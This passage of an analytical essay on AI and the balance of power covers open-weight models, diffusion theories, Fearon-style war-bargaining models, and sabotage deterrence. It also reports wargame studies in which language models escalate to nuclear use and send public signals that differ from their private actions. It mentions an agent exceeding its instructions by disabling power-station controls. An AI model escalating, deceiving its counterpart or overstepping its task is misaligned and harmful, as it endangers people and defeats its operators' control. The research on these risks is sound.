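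These limits lengthen the American lead over countries that rely on American models. They do little to extend that lead over a country that builds its own models, and may even help that country. RANE warns that the limits could slow American innovation and let Chinese companies win foreign customers. The interruptions of 2026 lasted weeks, which was too short to affect research much, but a foreign ministry choosing a supplier would have noticed them.

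### Where middle powers stand

Segal counts the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea as middle AI powers. None of them can match the two leaders in every part of AI, so each hopes to become strong in one, such as chips, energy or talent. Segal doubts they can become fully independent. If models keep needing enormous amounts of money and electricity, or start to speed up AI research themselves, the middle powers may never catch up. Pruet and colleagues add that if important abilities need much more computing than anyone has yet used, only the United States and perhaps China could develop them, and other countries could become militarily irrelevant without some international agreement.

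In the meantime, middle powers can use American models or download Chinese ones. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that on 1 June 2026 the European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos. Less than two weeks later, Washington barred foreigners from Fable. The agreement could not protect European users from a decision by the American government. Segal points out that companies might also cut off a weaker state themselves, for example in a dispute over taxes.

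An open-weight model carries less risk of that kind. A government that runs Kimi K3.1 Pro is about five months behind the frontier, and a successful attack with the model cost around $42 in AISI's harder test. But the government still depends on Chinese companies for the next model. If those companies stopped publishing weights and the government had no other source of new models, a year of progress at AISI's estimated rate would leave it behind by a further factor of nearly six.

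A middle power therefore has most to gain from using both sources and being able to switch between them quickly. Cooperation could also help. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger together. They could share the cost of testing models and repairing common software, neither of which requires building a frontier model.

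### What an innovation demands of an organisation

A state does not necessarily benefit from having a technology early. Britain's navy built the first true aircraft carriers at the end of the First World War but treated them mainly as support for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies reorganised around carrier aircraft and overtook the British.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz uses this case in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) to support his adoption-capacity theory. He argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation has to change to use it well. The table sets out the theory's main predictions.

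| | Little change needed | Much change needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cost** | Many states adopt it quickly | Newer and more flexible organisations gain |
| **High cost** | Rich states gain | Few states adopt it, and early adopters keep their lead longest |

Change is harder for an old organisation with a settled idea of its main task. Its senior people rose by being good at the existing way of working, and they decide who gets promoted next.

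Building a frontier model is expensive, but running one against a network is cheap. If cost were the only constraint, attacks with AI agents would already be widespread, and to some extent they are. ARTEX spread within weeks to criminals and apparently to Chinese state hackers, who had few procedures to change. Large agencies fit Horowitz's account better. The small targeting cell in the US Army's Maven exercises did the work of a much larger one because the army had changed who did what. The NSA was still describing its gains as yet to come.

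The theory fits less well if the technology itself reduces the need for organisational change. A carrier fleet needs pilots, mechanics and years of practice, whereas a user can give ARTEX a goal in plain language. As agents improve, more states may be able to attack without the organisation this used to require.

Defence still requires organisational change, because a hospital or power company can't install patches quickly without changing how it works. By Horowitz's reasoning, the ability to attack should therefore spread faster than the ability to defend, and states whose organisations adapt easily should gain most in the period before defence catches up.

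### Invention or spread

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that people pay too much attention to who invents an important technology. The technologies that have changed the balance of economic power, such as machine tools, electricity and computers, are useful in almost every industry. They raise a country's productivity only when ordinary companies adopt them, which takes decades. The country that spreads them most widely gains the most, and to do that it needs many competent engineers more than it needs a few brilliant ones.

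In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, then one of the most advanced industries. The United States still overtook the other industrial powers. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine-based manufacturing across many American industries and the training of large numbers of mechanical engineers to run it. In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many observers expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, because American companies used computers more widely.

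Pruet and colleagues suspect that AI is at an early point in the same process. They note that factories at first simply replaced their central source of mechanical power with electricity, and suggest that people may be using AI in a similarly limited way.

The evidence on economic output supports Ding so far, since AI tools have raised programmers' activity much more than their software releases. Ding's theory also offers middle powers some hope, because a country can spread a technology through its economy without having invented it. Segal reports that middle powers are counting on this.

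It is harder to say whether AI is spreading faster in the United States or China. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. That suggests much wider paid use of the American models, but many of the customers for those models are abroad. Chinese companies also earn nothing when a factory downloads one of their free models and runs it.

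Ding's argument applies poorly to a stock of zero-days, because a cyber command of a few hundred people can use a better model without any change in the wider economy, and can gain from a lead of a few months. Spread still matters in defence, because whether an attacker can use those zero-days depends on how well thousands of ordinary companies look after their computers.

### The case for moving early

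Slow adoption can cancel a technical lead. If L is the leader's head start in months, and the two states take A and B months respectively to put a new model to use, the leader's operational advantage in months is:

L + B − A

Suppose Estmark gets a model five months before Corvia but needs a year to approve it, connect it to its systems and train staff, while Corvia needs only four months. Corvia then starts using the model nine months after Estmark got it, and three months before Estmark starts using it.

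Richard Danzig, the former Secretary of the Navy who warned that armed forces might be unable to absorb AI, argues that American security agencies should start preparing for it now. His RAND paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity, and National Security: The Fierce Urgency of Now* (2025), contends that AI will soon transform cyber attack and defence and that those who move first stand to gain. AISI's figures, which put the lead at 4 to 7 months, strengthen his point about timing, because an agency that starts preparing when a model arrives may finish after its rivals have one that is just as good.

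Officials may be held back more by a lack of conviction than by a lack of knowledge. One expert told Pruet and colleagues that the problem was "a visceral belief gap" and that officials needed direct experience with the systems. Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general, described decision-makers torn between claims that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. An official who has watched an AI agent take over a test network overnight is more likely to change a procedure than one who has read a briefing about it.

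Agencies also have good reasons to delay. An agency that waits five months gets the same ability from an open-weight model, often at a lower price, and can learn from others' mistakes. Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment also suggested that early users are the most likely to trust a system too much.

These objections apply mainly to depending on a particular model. Much of the work that takes an agency a year doesn't require a specific model. The agency can settle in advance who may approve an operation, connect its databases, and practise with whatever model it has. A rival can download a new model in an afternoon, but its staff would still have to learn when to distrust it.

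### When the supplier sets conditions

Pruet and colleagues report that private spending on advanced AI may now exceed the military research budget of nearly every country. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. When private companies hold a country's AI lead, its government can use that lead only on terms the companies agree to.

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic showed how this can go wrong. Anthropic wanted to keep limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. When they could not agree, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, which discourages other contractors from using its products.

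The limits themselves probably did little to reduce US power over other states, because neither prevents an agency from breaking into a foreign network, translating intercepts or tracing a rival's supply chains. The breakdown did more damage, because the Maven Smart System depended on Claude. An organisation that changes models has to rebuild its connections, repeat its tests and retrain its users. If that took six months, it could use up a six-month lead.

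Anthropic's defenders can argue that a developer understands where its model is unreliable and that a government should not be able to force the developer to allow uses it considers unsafe. The Pentagon's supporters can argue that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country defends itself. For relative power, it matters more that other American companies had models nearly as good as Anthropic's. A state with several capable suppliers can withstand a dispute with one of them, as long as its systems can run on more than one model.

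China's government has firmer control over its companies. Segal describes a policy of military-civil fusion, which moves civilian technology to the armed forces, and considers the stable relationship between party and industry one of China's advantages. He thinks American policymakers should build strong relations with their companies, since politicising them could slow innovation and make foreign partners distrust American AI. China's control is also limited, because the interests of companies and the state don't always match. For example, the Pentagon can download Moonshot's best model because the company put it on the internet.

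## How a shift in power can lead to coercion or war

A state that gains power over a rival can demand more from it, and the rival can give way or fight. Fighting usually does the rival more harm, so most shifts in power should lead to concessions. War needs a further explanation, because two governments that agree about who is stronger could settle on terms that reflect their relative power and avoid the losses of fighting.

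In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon gives two main reasons why rational governments sometimes fail to settle their disputes without war. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a motive to misrepresent it. They may also face a commitment problem, where a state can't credibly promise not to exploit greater strength later.

Suppose Estmark's AI will soon make it much stronger than Corvia. Estmark would promise to keep its future demands modest if this stopped Corvia from attacking now. But no court could enforce that promise, and once Estmark was stronger, it would have good reason to demand more. Corvia might therefore attack now even if it doesn't expect an invasion. In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade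 the United States, but control of much of the Gulf's oil would have given it great bargaining power over the United States.

### When the declining state prefers war

In a simple version of Fearon's model, Estmark and Corvia divide something worth 1 in each period, which could be a year. Estmark makes a demand, and Corvia accepts it or fights. Estmark would win a war now with probability p, and a war in any later period with the higher probability p′. The winner takes everything from then on. Both states value next period's gains at δ times this period's, and a war lowers Corvia's payoff by d in every period after it starts.

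If Corvia fights now, it can expect 1 − p − d per period, which adds up to:

(1 − p − d)/(1 − δ)

If it waits, Estmark will demand as much as it can without making Corvia fight. That leaves Corvia with 1 − p′ − d per period, what it would get from a war at the new odds. The most Estmark can do to compensate Corvia is to give it everything in the current period, so the best peace is worth:

1 + δ(1 − p′ − d)/(1 − δ)

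Corvia prefers war now if the first amount is larger, which simplifies to:

δp′ − p > (1 − δ)d

With p = 0.5, δ = 0.9 and d = 0.1, the threshold for p′ is about 0.57.

| Estmark's later chance of winning (p′) | Corvia's total if it fights now | Corvia's total under the best peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 4.0 | 4.15 |
| 0.57 | 4.0 | 3.97 |
| 0.70 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

In the first row, Corvia stays at peace, but Estmark coerces it into later accepting 0.35 per period instead of the 0.4 it would have had if the balance had not changed.

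A shift of seven percentage points could be enough for war. This threshold is low partly because Estmark sets the terms, so the losses a war would cause also let Estmark demand more in peacetime. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) uses a version in which the declining state makes the offers and war destroys a fraction of everything at stake. If that fraction is a tenth and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold rises to about 0.68. Powell's general rule is that bargaining fails when the shift in power within one period exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is the total the two states would save by not fighting.

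The model treats each government as a single person who knows the odds and cares only about the average result. It also assumes that the shift is certain and permanent, and that Corvia can't avoid it by finding allies or building its own AI. The formula requires p′ + d to be no more than 1, since Estmark can't take more than all of what is in dispute. The model shows which changes make war more attractive, but it can't predict a particular war.

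### Why speed matters

A shift in power that would cause war if it happened all at once can happen peacefully if it is spread over several periods. Suppose Estmark's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.7 in three steps, through 0.56 and 0.63. Each step is below the threshold at that point, so Corvia never prefers war. But to keep the peace, Estmark has to leave Corvia most of what is at stake during the rise. Estmark can take only 6, 3 and 10 percent in those three periods, but it can take 80 percent in every period afterwards. If the whole rise happened in one period, Estmark could not concede enough in that time to make up for what Corvia was about to lose.

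The length of a period, roughly the time two governments need to adjust their terms, therefore matters a great deal. If a new AI model changes the military balance in three months and a treaty takes three years, the balance will shift before diplomats can agree on new terms.

Fearon points out that a rising state may also benefit from limiting or giving away some of its new strength, because it then avoids an attack. European powers that won territory in the age of balance-of-power politics often let their rivals make compensating gains. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, notes that some rising states have created demilitarised zones or abandoned arms programmes to reduce their future power, and asks why rising states don't always do this.

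In AI, the nearest equivalent to compensation would be sharing the models. A leader that rents a model to its rival can cut off access in an afternoon, as the United States did to foreign users of Claude Fable 5, so the rival would be unwise to rely on that access. Publishing a model's weights is a much more credible commitment because nobody can take them back, but it also makes them available to every other government and to criminals.

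### Hidden and doubtful shifts

In the simple model, Corvia sees the shift coming and attacks. But if Estmark knew that Corvia would attack, it would have little reason to start the build-up. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains how the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro develop this point. If a military investment is fully visible and takes time to produce results, the threat of preventive war deters the state from making it, so no war follows. States that want to change the balance of power therefore try to keep their investments secret or ambiguous, and preventive wars come from uncertainty about what those states are doing.

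Suppose Corvia suspects a secret programme that would raise Estmark's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8. With the same δ and d as before, Corvia prefers war if it thinks the programme is more than about 22 percent likely to exist. At 25 percent, it would go to war even though it thought the programme probably did not exist. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 was partly a war of this kind, since Iraq had no stockpiles of the weapons that the invasion's supporters feared.

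States can easily suspect a rival of making AI progress, and the suspicion is hard to disprove because the same data centre can be used to serve customers or to research ways of finding submarines. Inspectors could count chips or measure a site's electricity use, which would help to rule out a very large secret training run. They would learn much less about a better training method or an unreleased model.

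### Gradual, abrupt and uneven progress

Pruet and colleagues consider two countries, one leading in AI and the other permanently behind. The leader can race ahead or agree to preserve rough parity. The other country can wait or try to cripple the leader's AI before it is too late. If AI improves gradually as resources grow, the country that is behind loses more by attacking than by waiting. If AI improves abruptly and quickly gives the leader a decisive advantage, an attack becomes more attractive. In either case, the leader wants to keep its lead because AI is valuable even without military use.

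This fits the model, in which gradual progress keeps each step below the threshold but an abrupt advance can cross it in one period. Pruet and colleagues also describe "spiky" progress, in which AI becomes extraordinary in some narrow areas, and give cybersecurity as an example. They don't work out what the weaker country would do in that case.

OpenAI's models went from never solving the Zero Energy network to always solving it within a few months. But such a jump in hacking ability changes the odds of war only to the extent that hacking affects who wins. Suppose a successful opening cyberattack adds five percentage points to Estmark's chance of victory, and better AI raises the attack's chance of success from 20 to 90 percent. Estmark's chance of victory then rises from 51 to 54.5 percent, but Corvia would prefer war only if it expected that chance to reach about 58 percent. Five points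 may be too high, since cyberattacks have played only a supporting role in past wars. An equally sudden advance in finding submarines or missile launchers could be far more dangerous.

The assumption that one country stays behind is also doubtful, because open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. A follower that expects to catch up has less reason to attack, but the leader may be tempted to use its advantage before losing it. Suppose Estmark's chance of winning were 0.8 for one period and then fell back to 0.5. Fighting at once would give it 7, assuming that war still reduces its payoff by 0.1 per period. Peace would give it only 6.4, even if it took everything for that period before going back to its usual share. With a temporary chance of 0.7, it would do better to stay at peace. A lead of a few months is short compared with the time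 an army needs to prepare an invasion, so the leader would be more tempted to use a cyberattack or a diplomatic ultimatum.

### Espionage that looks like preparation for attack

AI could also bring states closer to war without shifting power between them. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), Ben Buchanan argues that states often break into one another's networks for defensive reasons, such as finding out what a rival's hackers are planning. The victim often can't tell this from preparation for sabotage, so it may assume the worst and respond with intrusions of its own, which alarm the first state.

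States can also misjudge who the intruder is. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, someone broke into American military computers. Officials suspected Iraq, but the intruders were two teenagers in California and an Israeli hacker.

AI agents make this problem worse by allowing more intrusions, so a victim will find more of them during any crisis. They also shorten the time between breaking into a network and controlling it, so a government that used to have weeks to work out what an intruder wanted may now have hours. An agent that goes beyond its instructions could add to the confusion by stopping a power station's controllers when the spy agency using it meant only to copy files.

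But governments have tolerated much of this in peacetime. After the United States discovered in 2020 that Russian intelligence had entered federal agencies' networks through software from the company SolarWinds, it imposed sanctions and expelled diplomats. It did not use force over Volt Typhoon either, although it had concluded that the group was preparing for sabotage. The danger is probably greatest when two states already expect to fight, or when one finds an intruder in a system that controls its nuclear weapons. An intruder who only wanted to know whether the nuclear force was on alert would look much like one who meant to disable it.

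Rivals could agree to stay out of nuclear command systems while still spying on everything else. Neither could fully verify the other's compliance, but each would have a selfish reason to comply, since neither gains from making the other think it is about to lose control of its weapons. Buchanan also suggests steps that a state can take alone, such as telling software makers about zero-days it has found. This is more convincing than a statement of peaceful intent because the state gives up flaws it could have exploited.

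### Less time to decide

Pruet and colleagues warn that faster decisions could undermine stability and set off spirals of escalation. One reason is that speed can increase the advantage of striking first. In Fearon's model, a division of the stakes lasts only if neither state would do better by attacking without warning. Suppose Estmark has a 50 percent chance of winning a war with Corvia, whoever starts it, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 percent of the stakes by fighting. Any division that gives Estmark between 40 and 60 percent of the stakes will then keep the peace. If whichever state strikes first instead has a 62 percent chance of winning, Estmark will attack unless it has at least 52 percent of the stakes, and Corvia will attack if Estmark has more than 48 percent, so no division will keep the peace.

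Powell describes the advantage of striking first as a hidden shift in power, because a government that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to attack first. AI could increase this advantage if it let an attacker blind radars or cut communications in the first hour of a war.

Fearon doubts that this reasoning often causes war by itself. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the benefits of attacking first, but even they did not conclude that war was inevitable regardless of what diplomats agreed. They had lived in peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks first-strike advantages mainly leave less room for agreement, which makes other problems harder to solve.

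AI could also give leaders more time. If a government has 30 minutes to respond to a warning and its staff need 20 to analyse it, the leader has 10 minutes to think. Software that does the analysis in 5 minutes leaves the leader 25. The leader loses this extra time if the rival's attack also becomes faster, or if officials use the faster analysis to recommend action sooner.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Those statements don't guarantee that the humans will have enough time to decide. A minimum delay before any irreversible order would address that problem more directly, but a government will accept one only if it is confident its forces can survive the wait.

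### Confidence in the wrong forecast

Pruet and colleagues warn that better information can make a government too willing to fight. If only one side has that information, the two sides may also disagree about each side's odds of winning.

Fearon's example is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Japan had far better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and its chief of staff put the chance of victory at 50 percent if the attack began at once. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, so they refused to compromise. If "almost certain" means 90 percent, the two estimates add up to 140 percent. A peaceful settlement then exists only if the two sides expect their combined losses from war to equal at least 40 percent of the value of what they are disputing. Japan couldn't correct the Russian mistake because Russia would not have believed a simple announcement, and a convincing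 explanation would have revealed the plan of attack.

AI could produce the same disagreement about who would win if each government trusts a model that uses that government's secret evidence. Negotiation may not reveal the mistake. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders facing a stubborn opponent concluded that their chance of winning was lower than they had thought.

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) offers some early evidence about how language models judge a war as it happens. It gave models only the information available at each point in the first stages of the 2026 conflict in the Middle East. The models reasoned well about military posture and material limits. They first predicted that the conflict would be contained quickly, and described escalation and exhaustion only later. This is a single conflict, and human analysts may have made the same mistake, but a government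 deciding whether to start a war needs the first forecast to be right.

### Wargames played by language models

Researchers have tested how models behave in a crisis by having them play national leaders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises an early study of five models, in which all five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. Most of the models took violent or nuclear actions, but rarely.

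Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran the most elaborate of the recent experiments. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 two-player games as the leaders of nuclear-armed states. In each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and the opponent did not know it was accidental.

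In 95 percent of the games, at least one player used tactical nuclear weapons. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice an accident escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to all-out war. No player chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent backed down only 25 percent of the time.

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline, mostly because it stayed restrained while its opponents advanced. With a deadline, it won six of eight and was much more willing to use nuclear weapons. The models had been fairly good at predicting one another, but in one game with a deadline, Claude made a mistake when it mattered most. It was far ahead with a turn to go and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then made a strategic nuclear threat and won.

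In the games about a rising state and a declining one, the models always argued for acting before the balance shifted. This supports Fearon less than it appears to, because the models were partly repeating Payne's instructions. Those told them that the opportunity might not come again, and Claude quoted that line as a reason to attack. Every game also had a winner, so players had little to gain from a compromise that left both sides content.

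Jensen and colleagues used a simpler test and got much less aggressive answers. They gave eight models 151 nuclear-policy scenarios written by experts, and varied the wording and the country the model was advising. Each model answered every version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models threatened nuclear force in 8 to 22 percent of answers but recommended using it in fewer than 2 percent.

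Part of the gap arises because Jensen and colleagues report the share of choices that used nuclear weapons, while Payne reports the share of games that included nuclear use. Each of Payne's games involved about 31 choices. If a model used nuclear weapons in 1.9 percent of its choices, the highest rate that Jensen and colleagues found, and each choice were independent, about 45 percent of such games would include nuclear use. The remaining difference, from 45 to 95 percent, probably arises because opponents in Payne's games provoke one another and the loser gets nothing.

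The inconsistency may matter more than the average to a government that uses models as advisers. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. On 24 percent of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and milder action in others. A minister who asked only once would not see this variation. The models also chose nuclear options 31 percent of the time when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that this difference is not necessarily bias, because the two countries have different strategies.

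*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) reduced the problem to a game in which each player either attacks or does nothing. A player does best by attacking a peaceful opponent and worst by being attacked while peaceful. Four models played 80 games under each set of rules.

| Rules | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two players who don't know when the game will end | 65% |
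| The same, with three players | 81% |
| Two players who know the game lasts ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players who can send each other messages | 42.5% |

The messages were not binding, but they reduced the number of wars by about a third. This is mildly encouraging evidence that hotlines and other channels between rival governments might help prevent war, although language models may simply be more inclined than generals to believe a friendly message.

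None of these experiments shows how a government would behave. Real leaders have advisers, voters and generals who can object, and they could die in the war. Few studies compare models with people. Jensen and colleagues did not compare their models' answers with people's, though they cite an earlier simulated conflict between the United States and China in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gave six models and a group of MBA students the same briefings and choices in four geopolitical simulations, but the students may not decide as ministers would. The experiments are better evidence about the advice a government might receive from a model. They suggest that an agency should ask a model the same question many times, and with different deadlines, before relying on the answer.

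### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using deterrence to stop one state from using AI to dominate the others. They expect states to threaten to sabotage any rival project that makes an aggressive bid for dominance. This could range from a covert cyberattack that spoils a training run to a missile strike on a data centre. They argue that if every major power can do this, none will dare to make such a bid. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and argue that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

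*Superintelligence Strategy* gives states two reasons to sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence. A state that succeeded could threaten everyone else's survival, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone, including itself. To keep mutual deterrence stable, the paper recommends that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

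The proposal concerns superintelligence and is weaker for smaller advantages, because nobody can say how large an advantage would justify an attack. A state can't plausibly threaten to bomb a data centre over one update like Mythos Preview's, but several such updates could add up to a large advantage. The same computers also serve hospitals and banks, so attacking them would harm many people who had nothing to do with the threat.

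Sabotage is also worth less when it can only delay a rival, and even Stuxnet only delayed Iran's nuclear programme. In the earlier example with p′ = 0.7, permanently preventing Estmark's rise would be worth 1.8 to Corvia, while delaying it by one period would be worth only 0.18. Once Estmark has trained a model, it can store copies in many places, so an attack on one data centre will not destroy them all.

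A defender of the proposal could reply that vague thresholds make states cautious, since a government that doesn't know what will provoke an attack may stay well clear of anything that might. Covert sabotage is also less likely than bombing to start a war. But a state that sees little downside to sabotage may use it often, including against projects that are no threat, and its victims will retaliate. Its hackers would also have to break into a rival's data centres in advance, which creates the ambiguity that worries Buchanan.

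Hendrycks and colleagues describe an intermediate advantage they call "subnuclear dominance". A state that had it could subdue its rivals without disrupting nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. A threat of sabotage might be credible against a weapon that drastic. The AI advantages that states had by late 2026 were far smaller. Against those, building better defences and a comparable model seems more useful than threatening to attack data centres.

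### Why such shifts may not lead to war

Nuclear weapons are the best reason to expect that powerful states will not fight over AI. In the model with p = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, no shift in power makes war attractive once d reaches 0.4. Fighting is then worth at most 1 to Corvia, and Estmark can give it that much in the current period alone. A war in which Corvia lost its main cities would put d far above 0.4. If Corvia has nuclear weapons that would survive an attack, it also has less to fear from the later peace, because Estmark would risk its own cities by demanding too much.

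This protection doesn't cover every country, since most have no nuclear weapons, and states have used preventive force against weaker opponents, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Nuclear weapons also don't rule out coercion over smaller matters. A government will not start a nuclear war over a tariff or a week of idle cranes, so a rival with an AI advantage may still be able to extract a concession.

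The historical evidence is mixed on how often shifts in power cause war. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But Taylor counted only wars, and a fair test must also count the shifts that passed peacefully. The United States overtook Britain around 1900 without a war. In the early 1960s, American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not. Fearon also cites the political scientist Jack Levy's finding that preventive motives are rarely enough by themselves to cause war. In 1914, fear of Russia's growth made German leaders more willing to risk war, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

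Better information could also prevent wars. If AI had helped Russian analysts judge Japan's army correctly in 1904, the tsar might have offered a compromise. If both sides had accurate intelligence, their estimates would be closer and there would be more terms that both would accept.

Better information doesn't always make war less likely. Powell gives the example of Britain in the late 1930s, which was unsure how much Hitler wanted and made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. As British leaders learned more, they concluded that nothing they were willing to give would be enough, and they became readier to fight. In Fearon's model, a commitment problem can cause war even though both states know exactly how the balance of power will change. Information helps with commitment problems mainly by ruling out programmes that don't exist. If Corvia could lower its estimate of the chance that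 Estmark has a secret programme from 25 percent to 10 percent, it would no longer prefer war.
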